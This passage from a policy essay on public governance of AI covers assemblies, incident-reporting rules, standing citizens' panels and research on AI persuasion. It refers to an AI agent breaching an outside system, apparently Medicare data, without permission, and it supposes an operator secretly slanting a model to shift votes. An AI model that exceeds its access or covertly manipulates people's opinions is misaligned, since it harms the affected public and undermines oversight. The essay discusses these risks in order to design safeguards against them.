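METR's measurements help quantify the objection. METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in 2024 and early 2025, on tasks that mostly involve software. At the faster pace, it would grow almost threefold during a six-month citizens' assembly and eightfold in a year. An assembly that began by asking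 what agents could safely do alone might therefore report on agents that had since been replaced by more capable ones.

This is a further reason to give assemblies lasting questions instead of detailed rules about what current models can do. For example, the latest time horizon doesn't affect whether a stranger harmed by an agent should be told. OpenAI announced the removal of the faulty GPT‑4o less than a week after launching it, so an operator can act quickly on a complaint when it wants to.

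In the Medicare case, OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took nine to inform the prime minister's office. Nine days is too long in an emergency, but it was only about a tenth of the total delay. Companies also partly choose the pace of development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. A company that shortens the time available for public decisions can't fairly use the lack of time as a reason to decide alone, although fear of less careful competitors does give it a partial excuse.

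Agreeing on rules in advance, as with fire regulations, lets slow institutions govern fast decisions. A legislature could require an operator to suspend any agent that enters an outside system without permission, and to tell the system's owner within three days of finding out. Anthropic's June proposal would have companies report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. If that rule had covered the Medicare breach, and the 15 days had started when OpenAI recorded it, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before Services Australia received the email. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days. To do that, the law would also have to require operators to monitor their agents.

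A standing panel of citizens could deal with some of the cases that rules don't anticipate. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members, chosen by lot, serve for 18 months, set the subjects for larger assemblies and follow up their recommendations. A similar panel for AI would already be trained when a dispute arose, so it could meet within days. It could decide, for example, whether an emergency restriction should continue after its first fortnight, though it would still be far too slow to decide on the shutdown itself. A small permanent group is also easier to lobby than a new assembly, so its members should change often and declare their contacts with the industry.

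### AI that persuades the people who judge it

Public judgement has less value if the system under discussion can shape it. Condorcet's result depends on independent votes. If 101 people ask the same chatbot what to think and all adopt its answer, their vote contains little more information than one person's.

AI systems have become very good at changing minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a social or political question online, against either another person or OpenAI's GPT‑4. Some opponents also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT‑4 was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was about as persuasive as the humans. A chatbot that keeps months of a user's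 conversations may hold far more information about that person.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that the models persuaded mainly by supplying large numbers of factual claims, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. People who think they are becoming better informed may therefore be learning false claims, which is especially dangerous when they have to judge facts they can't check, such as how well a biological safeguard works.

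Both experiments tested single conversations, so they don't show what would happen if an operator secretly slanted its model slightly for months. Even a 1-percentage-point shift in opinion would be enough to reverse a vote of 50.4 to 49.6 per cent.

Even open persuasion can affect public input into AI governance. Someone may well ask a chatbot to explain the issue just before deciding how to answer a consultation, and the organisers would never see that conversation.

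That risk is greatest when the operator has a stake in the outcome. OpenAI would prefer some answers about its own rules to others, and many people would ask ChatGPT for advice on them. Companies have also begun to consult people through AI interviewers, as Anthropic did with nearly 81,000 users, and an interviewer's follow-up questions can unintentionally steer an answer. Organisers of a consultation could publish the interviewer's instructions, use models from several companies, and have human interviewers question a random part of the sample. If that group's answers differed noticeably from those given to the AI interviewers, the organisers would know that the choice of interviewer was affecting the result.
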